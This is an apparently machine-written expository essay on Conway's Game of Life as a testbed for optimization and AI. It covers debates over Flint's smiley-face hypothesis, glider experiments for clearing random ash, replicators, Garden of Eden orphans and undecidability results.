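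The commenter itaibn0 made the most careful case for a fixed routine, by separating the intelligence a pattern has from the intelligence needed to design it. Finding a way to clear ash might take great ingenuity, but the designer can then write the method into the corner, and the pattern only has to carry it out. This works if the board is much the same everywhere. Our universe looks uniform on the largest scales, but between atoms and galaxies it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence helps in dealing with that variety. A settled soup seems to have nothing between the small debris and the uniform whole. Cornu and Hilhorst's measurements fit this view, since the state of one cell was not useful for predicting the state of another more than about 50 cells away.

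However, a board of this size contains many rare objects. An object that appears once in 10^20 cells of ash would appear about 10^40 times. A fixed routine would have to deal with debris that no enthusiast has ever seen, or at least survive it and try again. Gurkenglas allowed for this by moving the walls forward as each area was cleared, so that a bad encounter would not undo all the earlier work.

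A machine that could not rely on a list of known objects would have to work out what it was facing. *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* describes how it might do this. The machine sends out a probe and waits to see whether an echo returns. It then updates the probability of every arrangement the probe could have hit, accounting for how the probe would have changed each one, and uses these probabilities to choose the next probe. This would be very slow, but it is recognizably perception, cognition and action.

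Vanessa Kosoy argued that even this would not be enough to make the pattern an AI. The designer knows Life's rule and that the rest of the board is random, so the pattern has nothing general left to learn. In Kosoy's view, an AI should be able to reach its goal while also discovering the rule or regularities in the starting board. Kosoy suggested filling the rest of the board in a way that favours patterns with short descriptions, much as AIXI favours short programs. The board would then contain regularities that the designer could not know in advance. Kosoy's argument is a good reason to think Flint's version of the question doesn't require learning. It may still require sensing, because the designer can't work out from the statistics of ash whether a particular machine will have a block in front of it.

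Sensing also runs into the avoider's problem, that no warning can travel through empty space faster than a glider. Flint replied that signals in our nerves are also far slower than light. We cannot block individual photons, but we learn a great deal from them collectively and most do not harm us. He suggested that machines in Life seem fragile because people build them at the scale of single gliders, which is like building a machine in our world from a handful of atoms. The corner has room for larger machines, but size alone does not protect a machine whose parts each depend on gliders arriving on time, so the designer would also need spare parts and a way to replace broken ones.

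### Trees, bacteria and the word "AI"

Richard Ngo thought Flint's argument involved a sleight of hand. The randomness that makes the board hard to control also makes it hard to keep an AI running there. Anyone who could keep an AI running there could probably build something much simpler that drew the face. He also gave trees and bacteria as a counterexample, since they started small and radically changed the Earth.

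Flint accepted the example and drew the opposite conclusion. He sees no difference in kind, on this measure, between trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs. All of them can start small and reshape large regions, which rocks, armchairs and Mars rovers cannot. He had almost called his idea "the life hypothesis". Ngo objected that some of these things are intelligent and others are not, and that Flint seemed to be using "AI" in a highly nonstandard way. Flint answered that a robot able to gather resources and reproduce as well as a bacterium would count as AI at any robotics conference.

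Including trees and bacteria fits poorly with Flint's own definition. Bacteria filled the air with oxygen, but no small change to the first bacterium would have made its descendants arrange the Earth into a smiley face. Bacteria have influence but are not retargetable in Krakovna and Kumar's sense, and Flint added the requirement about arbitrary shapes to exclude such systems.

So part of the dispute is about what to call a successful pattern. If "AI" covers anything that spreads and maintains itself as bacteria do, the hypothesis is nearly true by definition, because a pattern could hardly take over a hostile board in any other way. A contributor to *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* had asked people to stop using the term and say what they meant. The contributor suggested, as one possible meaning, a self-modifying structure that represents the surrounding board and uses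 that representation to plan. Under this definition the hypothesis is a bold claim, and a single routine that cleared the board without planning would refute it.

The remaining questions are factual. The first is whether any corner pattern succeeds on 99 per cent of boards, and commenters disagreed sharply about it. JBlack strongly expected that nothing in Life could withstand a random board, while gwern thought a good Life designer could manage it without much difficulty. If some patterns do succeed, the second question is how many different situations they have to tell apart, and whether a list of responses prepared in advance could cover them all. Trials with real ash can give evidence on both questions, however one defines AI.

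### Contests between small patterns

A much smaller experiment gives some evidence about which patterns gain influence over a board. In *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life*, Turney (2019) made patterns compete in the Immigration Game, a two-player version of Life that Don Woods invented in 1971. Live cells are red or blue. Births and deaths follow Life's usual rule, and a new cell takes the majority colour among its three live neighbours. Each player starts with one small pattern, called a seed, and the player whose colour gains more cells by the end wins.

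Turney used boards with joined edges so that the seeds could not avoid each other indefinitely. Two seeds, each 24 cells wide, played on a board of 144 by 72 cells for 1,296 generations. In one game he calls typical, blue grew from 27 live cells to 236 and red from 24 to 228. Blue won because it gained 209 cells and red gained 204.

Turney began with 200 random seeds, each five cells square. To make a new seed, a program picked two at random, copied the one that had won more games and changed the copy slightly. The new seed replaced the worst in the population. Each run made 20,000 new seeds. Turney then tested the best against random seeds with the same dimensions and number of live cells, and against 29 patterns made by people. Each row of the table adds another way of making new seeds to the ways used in the rows above it.

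| Way of making new seeds | Average area | Wins against random seeds | Wins against human-made patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping cells | 25 | 74.3% | 47% |
| Adding or removing rows and columns | 33 | 84.6% | 51% |
| Combining parts of two similar seeds | 30 | 81.0% | 52% |
| Joining two whole seeds side by side | 94 | 93.6% | 73% |

The random opponents had the same size and density, so the wins in the third column must come from how the cells were arranged. A small starting pattern can therefore have a large and fairly reliable effect on how much of the board ends up in its colour, even with an opponent nearby.

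Results against individual human-made patterns varied widely around the average. The best evolved seeds won only 3 per cent of their games against a spacefiller, a pattern designed to fill empty space as quickly and densely as possible, which had more than ten times their area. They won 96 per cent against a collection of eaters, which do not grow. The eater is the standard example of a robust pattern, but it has almost no influence by this measure. The seeds also won every game against a large random soup, probably because a soup starts with many live cells and loses most of them as it settles.

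None of these patterns plans anything. Turney had suspected that evolution could keep producing better seeds because Life can support a universal computer. *Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution in Immigration Games* (2020) examined this using some of the 8,192 related rules and supports a simpler explanation, that the rule only has to let seeds grow.

The contests reward quantity, whereas Flint asks for a particular arrangement. Turney (2020), in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, found that the more successful seeds left more ash and more kinds of ash. This helps a seed win the Immigration Game, but a designer trying to draw a face would want the opposite.

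Colour is also an imperfect record of influence. *Evolution of Symbiosis in the Game of Life* (Turney, 2021) uses it to show which seed was responsible for each part of the final board. But if two red cells and one blue cell produce a birth, the new cell is red, although it would not have been born without the blue one. Turney therefore introduced a version with two more colours, which mark cells whose ancestry includes contact with the other side.

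The spacefiller comes closest to a counterexample to the AI hypothesis, since it takes over a board many times its size without sensing anything. Flint could reply that the spacefiller, like the exploding star, makes only one kind of arrangement. The board it filled was also empty except for one small opponent, while a pattern leaving Flint's corner would meet debris almost at once.

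## Clearing the debris: experiments with random ash

Most of the board outside Flint's corner would turn to ash long before a pattern from the corner could reach it. To draw anything there, the pattern would first have to clear the ash away, and a replicator spreading across a random board would have the same problem. Life enthusiasts have worked on this since at least 1994. They have cut long, narrow paths through ash by firing gliders at it, but their early attempts at wider paths failed.

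### What a soup leaves behind

In the newsgroup discussion *Ash*, Shintyakov (2008) put the final density of live cells at about 0.02798, slightly below LifeWiki's figure of 0.0287, and found that it hardly depends on how many cells were live at the start. In the ash left by the R-pentomino, for example, 16 of the 19 stationary objects are blocks, blinkers or beehives. If an average object has four or five live cells, a density of 0.028 means roughly one object for every 13-by-13 square, so a glider fired into ash soon hits something.

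Ash takes thousands of generations to form, but Cornu and Hilhorst measured very little change after 20,000. Ash also forms on grids that aren't square. In *Penrose Life*, Hill, Stepney and Wan ran Life from random starts on a Penrose tiling, whose tiles never form a repeating arrangement. The boards settled sooner than on a square grid and left sparser ash, with more long-period oscillators.

When gliders are fired into ash, the rarer objects matter as well as the common ones. A glider that hits a block usually moves or destroys it, so the next glider encounters something different. But an eater facing the right way absorbs a glider and returns to its original form, so a single eater can permanently block a lane if the gliders are far enough apart.

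Some other objects absorb gliders in pairs. The first glider leaves a boat beside the object and the second removes the boat, which restores the original arrangement. Enthusiasts call these objects boat-bit catchers. They include the snake, the aircraft carrier and the shillelagh, which are small still lifes, and the beacon, an oscillator made of two diagonally touching blocks whose inner corners flicker on and off.

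### Clearing a field of blocks

*Louis Howell's question of block clearing in life (simple solution)* (Callahan, 1994) describes a way to clear scattered blocks without knowing where they are. Callahan assumed that the blocks lie in a diagonal band with empty space along its lower edge. Three gliders, travelling one behind another through the empty space, destroy the first block they meet that reaches into the lowest diagonal of the band. If at most k blocks touch any diagonal, k of these triplets are enough to clear the lowest one. The empty space is then one diagonal wider, so the machine can aim one diagonal higher and repeat. For a band 100 diagonals wide with at most 10 blocks touching each, this takes up to 3,000 gliders.

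The method works only if the blocks are far enough apart that destroying one doesn't disturb another. Howell, who had asked the original question, replied that even a very sparse soup leaves blinkers as well as blocks, and that some of these will be close together. Callahan agreed that sparse fields are not much like the debris people usually see, because even a small pattern can produce a large area of ash at the normal density.

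He also saw a reason why clearing ash blindly might be possible. Suppose a block could be in any of ten places. A given salvo turns each possibility into exactly one result, and some of the results may be the same, so the number of possibilities can shrink but not grow. Repeated salvos might therefore reduce them until only empty space is left. Callahan doubted that this would work in dense ash, because the reactions spread beyond the small area the designer has considered. Once they reach an unknown object outside it, the number of possibilities grows again.

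He tried tunnelling through dense ash by firing a stream of gliders along one lane. The gliders usually made progress for a while through small, contained reactions. Then one collision would set off an explosion, and the gliders behind would keep feeding it until it spread back along the tunnel and undid most of the progress. With one glider every 30 generations, the debris always seemed to back up to the source. A period of 24 did better against blocks, but he had not tested it carefully. He suggested pausing the stream whenever an explosion began, to let the debris settle before the next glider arrived.

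### Cutting a path with one lane

About twenty years later, a Life enthusiast, itaibn, found that slower streams could work. According to *Life inside the game of life*, a thread on the ConwayLife forum, the idea came from a simulation that had gone wrong. Itaibn had disturbed a breeder, a pattern that keeps producing glider guns, and the resulting chaos destroyed most of the guns. One survived with debris in front of it, and its gliders eventually cleared a path through the debris to empty space.

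Itaibn first repeated this by hand, adding each glider only when the debris from the last had settled. The gliders eventually cleared a path about 460 cells long, but debris twice reached the place where they were being created and would probably have wrecked a real gun there.

Itaibn then wrote a script for longer trials. It randomly filled a diagonal strip of overlapping 400-by-400 squares, giving each cell a 50% chance of being live, and let the strip settle for 20,000 generations. It then added gliders at regular intervals, always at the same point. These are the results, along with those from some shorter trials.

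| What itaibn fired | What happened |
|---|---|
| One lane, a glider every 1,000 generations | Path got longer |
| One lane, every 200 generations | Path got longer, by about one cell per 20 gliders |
| One lane, every 100 or every 30 generations | Seemed not to work |
| One lane, at odd intervals | Path sometimes grew by a few thousand cells, then shrank |
| Two neighbouring lanes in turn, 1,000 gliders each | Seemed to work at first, then failed in further trials |
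| Lightweight spaceships | Seemed unable to form a path |

In some runs the gliders cleared a path 10,000 cells long. With one glider every 200 generations, this would take about 200,000 gliders and 40 million generations. A glider crosses an empty board a thousand times faster than the path grows. Even so, at this rate a path could cross Flint's board in about 4 × 10^33 generations, a tiny fraction of the time he allows.

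Slow streams probably do better because more of the explosions have ended by the time the next glider arrives. By Blok and Bergersen's formula, about 27 per cent of the disturbances that follow a one-cell change last at least 30 generations, 12 per cent last at least 200, and 4 per cent last at least 1,000. A glider collision involves more cells, so its shares are probably higher, but they should fall with duration in the same way.

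The difference between even and odd periods is harder to explain. Dave Greene, another Life enthusiast, had recommended odd periods because a slow stream with an even period often grows a "crystal" when it hits a block in the wrong place. A crystal is a regular structure that grows back towards the source with each glider or group of gliders. In 1994, Callahan had seen a similar trail of paired beehives grow back along a slow stream. Itaibn saw many crystals too, but nearby still lifes eventually disrupted them. He suspected that growing and then destroying crystals was part of what made even periods work.

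These trials are good evidence that a path can grow on average, but weaker evidence of how far it would go. Itaibn called them ad hoc and used no statistical tests, and a path could grow or shrink by hundreds of cells by chance. The strip in itaibn's posted script was only slightly longer than 10,000 cells, so some of the best runs may have stopped because they ran out of ash. The script also wiped a small rectangle at the source before adding each glider, so debris could never stop the stream. Callahan's program had also created the gliders itself, to avoid depending on a fragile gun. The only real gun that cut a path and survived was left over from the disturbed breeder, and a single case doesn't show how often a gun would last.

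Eaters also limit how far a path can extend. Using Achim Flammenkamp's published counts of ash objects, itaibn first estimated that a path could reach 2.6 million cells before an eater blocked it. Others on the forum pointed out that this estimate left out most boat-bit catchers. They also noted that two gliders can collide to make an eater, so a stream that stirs up the ash may create eaters more often than a soup does, although the next glider in the stream might destroy such an eater. After seeing eaters and catchers block several of the scripted runs, itaibn withdrew the figure as a vast overestimate. The most common of these obstacles was the beacon, which could absorb any stream with a fixed period.

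A less regular stream might get past a beacon. In 1994 Paul Derbyshire suggested spacing the gliders according to a Fibonacci sequence, which never repeats. People on the later thread suggested random timing or pairs of gliders on nearby lanes. A pair would also help with ordinary eaters, since an eater that can absorb one glider will not usually be in position to absorb the other.

### Why a wider path is harder

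In the discussion of Flint's question, Oscar Cunningham described firing gliders slowly at ash along 20 adjacent lanes. He had hoped the average collision would destroy more ash than it created, but the ash grew into a heap that extended back towards the source. Another commenter had tried something similar with glider guns and got the same result.

This doesn't contradict itaibn's results, because a single lane can stay open even if the total amount of ash increases. A glider touches only what lies in or right beside its lane, so debris thrown further to the side can stay there. Callahan had noted that the scrambled areas beside a tunnel are harmless once they settle, as long as nothing touches them again. With 20 lanes, debris thrown out of one lane often lands in another, where the next glider hits it and may set off a new explosion. The gliders therefore have to remove the debris to clear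 a wide path, rather than just push it aside.

A narrow path can still be useful, because universal construction needs only one lane of gliders, or two lanes close together, with a block at the far end to act as the elbow of a construction arm. Greene suggested pushing a block out along the path. But the arm also has to send gliders sideways to the building site, which is full of ash. Even pushing the block is risky if the reaction is wider than the path, because it will hit debris along the edges.

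Callahan wondered whether replicators could avoid the problem by living in a network of tunnels, with the ash between the tunnels left in place. Itaibn had a similar idea, a machine spread along many narrow paths with a logic gate wherever two paths crossed. The largest area it had to clear would then be the size of one gate. Itaibn acknowledged that it would be harder for such a machine to copy itself.

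Itaibn also saw a use for the gliders that occasionally came back along a path. The round trip takes eight generations for each cell of path, plus the time the collision takes, so a machine could time it to measure how far it had cleared. If no glider came back, the machine could treat the path as blocked by an eater or a crystal. But some gliders came back slightly out of line and clogged a cleared stretch of the path.

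### A replicator that can afford to fail

In 2009, replying to Shintyakov, Greene proposed a more cautious way to clear a building site, and he developed the idea in the thread that itaibn had started. A replicator would reach out from behind a screen of blocks and test the nearby space one cell at a time. Each test would create a spark, a small group of live cells that soon dies, beside the cell being tested. In empty space, the reaction would also send a glider back to the replicator as an "all clear". If the glider did not return on time, the spark must have hit something, and the replicator would cut a new path, push out a new elbow, and start again from the first cell. When every cell had passed, it would build a copy of itself there.

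The plan depends on a spark that destroys or shrinks most of the common objects in any orientation. Greene called this reaction purely hypothetical. If the spark hit something rare and caused a large explosion, the replicator might still benefit, because the explosion would replace the rare object with fresh ash, which consists mostly of common objects. But the explosions could also keep creating more debris than the replicator clears, forever.

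If an eater absorbed every test, the replicator would have to detect that it was stuck and try a different reaction. Debris might also, by chance, send back a false all clear. The replicator would then start building on a site still full of ash, which Greene expected to be disastrous.

The screen is more plausible. When a glider hits a single block, the collision never sends out another glider, and it usually moves or destroys the block. Blocks spaced far enough apart that their reactions don't interfere can therefore absorb at least a few stray gliders. Absorbing them wears the screen out, so the replicator has to keep repairing it. Each copy would need its own screen, because debris would keep arriving after it was built.

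Greene's main point was that none of this has to be foolproof. If a copy explodes, it leaves more ash, which a surviving neighbour can clear and build on again. Suppose each attempt at copying produces one new replicator with probability s, destroys the parent with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. The average number of replicators grows if s is greater than d. Greene's own condition, that a replicator should fail less than half the time, covers the case in which every failure destroys the parent.

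This standard is much easier to meet than Flint's, but a single replicator could still easily die out. If attempts are independent and s is greater than d, the chance that all its descendants eventually die is

d / s

With s = 0.6 and d = 0.4, the chance that a single replicator's line dies out is two in three. Ten replicators that start far apart have less than a 2 per cent chance of all dying out. These chances are the same if s = 0.06, d = 0.04 and the other 90 per cent of attempts change nothing. Harmless failures only take up time, so a replicator benefits from being slow and careful.

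On a real Life board the attempts would not be independent. A replicator that explodes may destroy its neighbours, and those in the middle of a colony have no room for copies, so growth depends on the ones at the edge. Growth alone also falls short of what Flint asked for, because a population in which some members are always exploding can spread across the board but cannot leave a clean picture behind.

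Greene thought the replicator would have a better chance in the ash from a very sparse soup, which is close to the kind of board where Schroeppel expected replicators.

### Would replicators take over?

Bill Gosper, who found the glider gun, believed that evolving replicators would dominate a large random board in the distant future. His view comes second-hand from a reader called acw, who commented on a blog post by mmcirvin (2011) and recalled a conversation from about five years earlier. Gosper thought that robust replicators were possible, and therefore that a large enough random board would contain some from the start. He did not expect them to evolve from the debris of a soup. They would be extremely rare at first, but they would multiply. Conway and his co-authors had likewise thought it probable, in their book on mathematical games, that intelligent, self-reproducing animals would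 eventually populate parts of a large random board.

The blogger mmcirvin doubted that replicators would win even if they existed. On Earth, early life probably used up the raw materials from which a second kind might have formed. Life has no raw materials, so patterns compete only for room. Since no influence travels faster than one cell per generation, the area any pattern can fill after t generations grows at most in proportion to t². Simple spacefillers already grow at this rate. A replicator could at best match it, and would probably fill less area in the same time because copying is slow. Spacefillers are also far smaller, and a pattern's chance of appearing in a soup doubles with each cell removed from its size.

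This would settle the matter on an empty board, but mmcirvin acknowledged that known spacefillers are too fragile to spread through ash. A well-adapted replicator might do better there, or some undiscovered breeder might be particularly good at destroying debris. Either would first have to survive in ash.

The commenter acw thought no replicator could do so, and offered a challenge to show why. A designer chooses a number N and builds a core N cells across, surrounded by a membrane N cells thick. The pattern runs on an empty field 100N cells across for an agreed time, perhaps 100N or 1,000N generations. It then runs again with the rest of the field filled at random. The designer wins if the core ends up in the same state both times. Acw believed nobody could win, because "Chaos is too radioactive."

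The challenge may be easier than acw thought, at least if the core can be as simple as a block. Since the designer chooses N, the membrane can be a million cells thick and filled with widely spaced blocks. The soup outside would settle after several thousand generations, with rare exceptions, and most stray gliders would stop near the membrane's outer edge. But such a wall also keeps the core from affecting anything outside, so winning this way would not show that a replicator is possible. The challenge is also too strict in one respect, since a replicator that responded to its surroundings would change its core and lose, even if it was doing well.

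Another critic argued that the real difficulty is finding out what is in the ash. A machine in Life can examine something only by sending a pattern into it. If the pattern hits debris, the collision changes the debris, usually makes it spread, and sends new gliders back at the machine from unpredictable directions. We can look at a rock without moving it because light is too weak to push it. Life has no probe that weak, since even a single glider can destroy a block.

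Cunningham's heap of ash supports this argument, while itaibn's paths show that hitting ash repeatedly does not always make matters worse. Greene's spark would also partly avoid the difficulty, because the replicator would only need to detect whether a cell was empty, not identify what it had hit. But the critic's objection applies fully to any machine that has to identify each object before removing it, as the probes in Gurkenglas's plan would.

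### From 2021 to 2026

Flint's article prompted enthusiasts to try again. In a later comment on the article, Greene said that experiments up to October 2021 had made a workable way of clearing space look much more likely than it had a year earlier, although the technology was not "entirely proven yet". He didn't expect it to be foolproof, but thought it might be reliable enough to let a very slow machine draw the smiley face on more than 99 per cent of boards.

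Greene gave no measured failure rate, and to succeed on 99 per cent of boards the size of Flint's, the machine must almost never suffer a failure it cannot repair. The firmest results are still Callahan's method for sparse blocks and itaibn's narrow paths, both of which used gliders whose source nothing could disrupt. It is still a conjecture that a machine could clear a wide site in ordinary ash, survive the debris it made, and build a working copy there.

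In the summer of 2026 enthusiasts were still searching for salvos that could clear ash. *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, another ConwayLife thread, mentions that one of them, PK22, had been looking for salvos made of lightweight, middleweight and heavyweight spaceships, which travel along rows and columns at c/2. The search turned up a block that can absorb a lightweight and a middleweight spaceship arriving together. In response, others on the forum built oscillators in which the same block absorbs pair after pair. This reaction is a problem for clearing ash, because ash is full of blocks and any block in that position would stop the pair.

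## Patterns that cannot be made and questions that cannot be decided

Better salvos may one day clear a wide site in ordinary ash, but mathematicians have proved that no salvo can make certain patterns. They have also proved that no algorithm can answer certain questions about the fate of patterns in every case. Both limits apply to any pattern meant to control a board, though people often overestimate what the second implies.

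### Why some patterns have no past

Two finite patterns are twins if swapping one for the other never changes the next generation, whatever surrounds them. In Life, a five-by-five square of dead cells and the same square with one live cell at its centre are twins, because the lone live cell dies without causing any births.

Edward Moore proved in 1962 that an automaton with twins must also have an orphan, a finite pattern that can occur only in a starting state. His proof counts patterns. Take a square 5m cells on a side and cut it into m² tiles, each five by five. A tile has 2^25 possible contents, but we can replace every tile that has a lone live cell at its centre with its blank twin, one tile at a time, without changing the next generation. The square therefore has at most

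(2^25 − 1)^(m²)

different successors. It determines the next state of every cell inside it except those in its outermost ring, which leaves a square 5m − 2 cells on a side. The number of patterns that would fit there is

2^((5m − 2)²) = 2^(25m² − 20m + 4)

Both numbers are smaller than 2^(25m²), the number of ways to fill the original square. Merging the twins reduces the count by a tiny fraction for every tile, so the reduction compounds with the area. Trimming the ring reduces it by a factor that depends only on the perimeter. When m is large enough, the reduction from merging twins is greater, so there are more patterns than successors, and at least one pattern has no predecessor. For these twins, m has to be about 465 million, so the proof guarantees that an orphan exists on a square 2.3 billion cells wide but doesn't show what it looks like.

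John Myhill proved the converse in 1963 with a similar count. If there is an orphan, a pattern that can never appear after the start, then there are too few possible successors for every large pattern to have its own, so some patterns must be twins. Together the two results make up the Garden of Eden theorem. A Garden of Eden is a whole board with no predecessor, and every such board contains an orphan.

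The theorem connects orphans with optimization. When an eater consumes a glider, the board ends up exactly as it would have been without the glider. Two boards that differed in finitely many cells have become the same, which can happen only under a rule that has twins. Any rule that lets a pattern erase all trace of a local disturbance therefore also has orphans, patterns that no earlier board can produce. Reversible rules allow neither this kind of erasure nor orphans.

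### The smallest known orphans

Before anyone had seen an orphan in Life, Moore's theorem guaranteed that they existed. Roger Banks and others at MIT found the first in 1971, in a box 33 cells by 9. LifeWiki's *Garden of Eden* lists the current records for different measures, and it counts live and dead cells separately because an orphan has to specify some of each.

| Record | Size | Found by |
|---|---|---|
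| Smallest box | 12 by 8 cells, 57 of them live | Steven Eker, 2016 |
| Fewest specified cells | 88 cells, 50 of them live | Steven Eker, 2017 |
| Fewest live cells | 45 live cells in an 11-by-11 box | Nicolay Beluchenko, 2009 |

Computer searches have shown that no orphan fits in a seven-by-seven square. Beer has given a heuristic argument that none fits in an eight-by-eight square either.

Orphans are common on a large enough random board. Cunningham's formula for random boards gives an expected count of about 3 × 10^33 copies of the 88-cell orphan on Flint's board at the start. One generation later there are none, and none can ever form again. Conway warned in a 1992 e-mail that "experience is a bad guide to large configurations" (quoted in Goucher's cp4space post *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled*). Almost all large patterns are orphans, though people who watch small patterns might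 conclude that orphans do not exist.

### A history of exactly n generations

In 1972 Conway offered $50 for a pattern that has a predecessor, but whose predecessors have none. An enthusiast known as mtve found one in 2016, along with patterns whose longest histories are two and three generations. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, gave an algorithm that produces such a pattern for any length of history. The two mathematicians, who work at the University of Turku in Finland, start from an infinite still life that repeats this tile in every direction:

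```
O O O . . .
. O . O O O
. . . . O .
```

In one pattern, every live cell has exactly three live neighbours and every dead cell has exactly four. If a live cell dies, its dead neighbours are left with three live neighbours and come alive. If a dead cell comes alive, its live neighbours then have four and die. Salo and Törmä proved that damage to any finite number of cells spreads left and right by one column per generation forever, and that the undamaged pattern has no predecessor except itself.

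To get a pattern with an n-generation history, the algorithm changes one cell, runs the rule for n generations and cuts out a rectangle around the damage. The rectangle is 12n + 61 cells wide and 16n + 55 high, which leaves enough undamaged pattern at the edges to determine what came before.

The damage is at most 2n + 1 columns wide. It must lose a column on each side with each step back in time, so n generations earlier it was at most one column wide. One generation before that, there could have been no damage. But this pattern stays undamaged if it starts undamaged, so that earlier state cannot exist. A block can regrow a lost cell and leave no trace of the loss, but damage to this pattern never disappears, and its width limits how old the pattern can be.

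### A patch that has always been there

Salo and Törmä also found a finite patch that can only have come from itself. It is an arrangement of 584 live and dead cells, a 22-by-28 rectangle with eight cells missing from each corner. They used a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions or proves that there is none, to show that if the patch is on the board now, it was in the same place one generation earlier. The same argument applies to each earlier generation, so the patch must have been on the starting board.

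Salo and Törmä completed the patch into a still life by adding live cells around it. No collision of gliders can build this still life. LifeWiki's *Glider synthesis* explains that the gliders in a construction should be able to come from infinitely far away, so we can move them back along their paths until the building site is empty. If they later built the still life, the patch would appear on a board that did not contain it at the start, which is impossible. For the same reason, no universal constructor can build it.

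This answered a question in Conway's 1992 e-mail, where he asked for a "Godlike still-life", one that could only have existed for all time. He had asked something similar in 1972, but allowed for "fading junk some distance away". Törmä said in the forum thread *Unproven conjectures* that this wording was too imprecise for him to be sure the patch qualified. It is still unknown whether a still life can force all of its own live cells, not just those in a patch.

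The first version of the still life had 374 live cells. Cunningham reduced it to 306 and proved that this is the minimum for the original patch. LifeWiki's *Unique father problem* records a series of smaller ones built around other patches. The smallest known, which 400spartans posted in *Stable patterns which are not glider-constructible* in April 2025, has 154 live cells. Its patch was first thought to need 251 specified cells. In July 2026 another enthusiast, amling, found a predecessor that broke the 251-cell version and showed that the patch works with one more dead cell specified, for a total of 252.

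There may be smaller examples with between 21 and 153 cells, since by January 2022 enthusiasts knew how to build every still life with up to 20. A still life without a self-forcing patch might also be impossible to build, but nobody knows how to prove that. The original patch comes from a repeating arrangement of blocks surrounded by small still lifes called snakes. LifeWiki's *Unique father problem/Smaller snakeblock agar patches* gives a 16-glider recipe for the snakes around one block, but nobody has found a recipe for any larger piece.

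A well-aimed glider can destroy a self-forcing patch, which can then never return. Salo and Törmä used this permanence to make a boundary, a closed ring of the pattern at least 22 cells thick. Nothing can cross the ring without permanently destroying part of it, so an observer who found an intact ring would know that nothing had crossed it since the first generation and that whatever was inside had developed independently of everything outside.

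### Questions no algorithm can answer

Life's rule determines what every pattern will do, but this does not guarantee a general way to find out whether a pattern will ever do a particular thing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If there were such an algorithm, we could write a program that takes the text of any program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program halts when given its own text. Our program would run forever if the answer is yes and halt if it is no. Given its own text, our program would therefore halt if and only if it did not halt, which is impossible.

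Machines such as Rendell's can run any program in Life, so the limit applies to Life too. A fixed procedure can turn any program into a finite pattern that runs it and produces a particular still life if and only if the program halts. No algorithm can determine, for every finite pattern, whether this still life ever appears, because such an algorithm could also be used to determine which programs halt.

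Whether a pattern dies out is also undecidable, provided a machine can clear itself away completely when its program halts. An algorithm that could identify the patterns that die out would then solve the halting problem. In Conway's design, the machine could pull back the blocks that serve as its memory and destroy them, and Goucher's metacell already removes all its own circuitry.

Running a pattern for long enough will show that it dies out or produces the object, if it ever does, but no method can show in every case that it never will.

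### From "no general method" to "unknowable"

Undecidability means that no single algorithm answers every case of a question. We can still answer particular cases, and we have proofs about many of them. For example, a block on an empty board will never die out. Any history in which the self-forcing patch appears must have had it on the starting board, and a finite calculation proved this for infinitely many boards.

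A question that is undecidable for automata in general may still be decidable for Life. Cunningham asked whether an algorithm can tell if a board with finitely many live cells is a Garden of Eden. If it is, searching larger and larger squares will eventually find an orphan, but if it isn't, the search might never end. For some two-dimensional automata, no algorithm can answer this question for every such board.

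In Life, an algorithm can decide whether a board with finitely many live cells has a predecessor. *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2019) proves that it is enough to draw a rectangle around the live cells, add a border of dead cells four thick, and look for a predecessor of the resulting finite pattern. If that pattern has one, so does the whole infinite board, because whatever lies outside the rectangle in the predecessor can be replaced with a repeating arrangement that still leads to dead cells. For a ten-by-ten pattern, this means searching the 2^400 ways to fill a 20-by-20 square, and a SAT solver can rule out most of them without trying each one.

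The fate of some individual patterns, however, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. For example, a machine in Life could search for a contradiction in those axioms and erase itself if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine will run forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this cannot be proved from the axioms. Showing that a particular pattern's fate is unprovable requires an argument like this about that pattern, not just the fact that Life can contain a computer.

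### What a controller's designer can know

No controller can produce a target that contains an orphan, and it can produce one that contains a self-forcing patch only if the patch was there from the start. These limits matter less when the target can be approximate, because the designer can change a small part that is an orphan and keep the rest. Flint's smiley face contains no orphans if it is made of separated blocks, because a still life is its own predecessor. This doesn't prove that a controller could draw it, since the self-forcing still life is also its own predecessor. But gliders can make blocks, and if closely packed blocks were too hard to place, the designer could space them out and accept a paler face. For an arbitrary target, the small number of possible starting corners is a much tighter limit than orphans or self-forcing patches.

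Undecidability rules out a general test for successful controllers. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, let C contain only the empty board, and let P be the set of boards that contain a particular still life. Asking whether a pattern is robust for P within C then means asking whether it ever produces the still life. No algorithm can answer this for every pattern, even on an otherwise empty board.

Flint's own question is decidable, because he asks about a finite board and sets a deadline. In principle, a computer could run a proposed corner with every possible filling for 10^60 generations and count the successes. But there are far too many fillings to try, since their number has about 3 × 10^59 digits. Salo and Törmä show that even confined machinery can be hard to predict. They seal a Turing machine with a fixed length of tape inside a self-forcing ring, and use it to prove that deciding whether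 one pattern can lead to another is PSPACE-hard. This means the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest of these problems take exponentially long.

A designer does not need a test that works for every pattern, because they choose which pattern to build. Callahan's method for clearing sparse blocks comes with a general argument that it works wherever the blocks lie, so nobody has to try every arrangement. A designer could likewise consider only controllers simple enough to prove things about. They would reject some controllers that work, but would not accept any that fail.

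For ordinary soups, such a proof is a long way off, though nobody has shown that it is impossible. Salo and Törmä write that they can say "essentially nothing" about what happens from random starting boards. They strongly suspect that typical boards, in one technical sense, do not tend towards complete emptiness, but they could not prove even that.

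## Reversible automata and optimization as entropy reduction

Salo and Törmä could prove very little about where random boards end up, but Life's rule does allow different boards to become the same. An eater relies on this when it consumes a glider, and so would any machine that cleared away ash regardless of its arrangement. As far as physicists can tell, the basic laws of our universe never merge two different states. Some researchers therefore suspect that Life is a misleading model for studying optimization, and have suggested using reversible automata, where every board has exactly one predecessor.

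### How Life loses information

*A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* describes a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with a single live cell deep inside it. The cell dies in one generation. A machine outside the square can't detect anything near the middle for hundreds of generations, and by then the board is exactly as it would have been if the cell had never been there.

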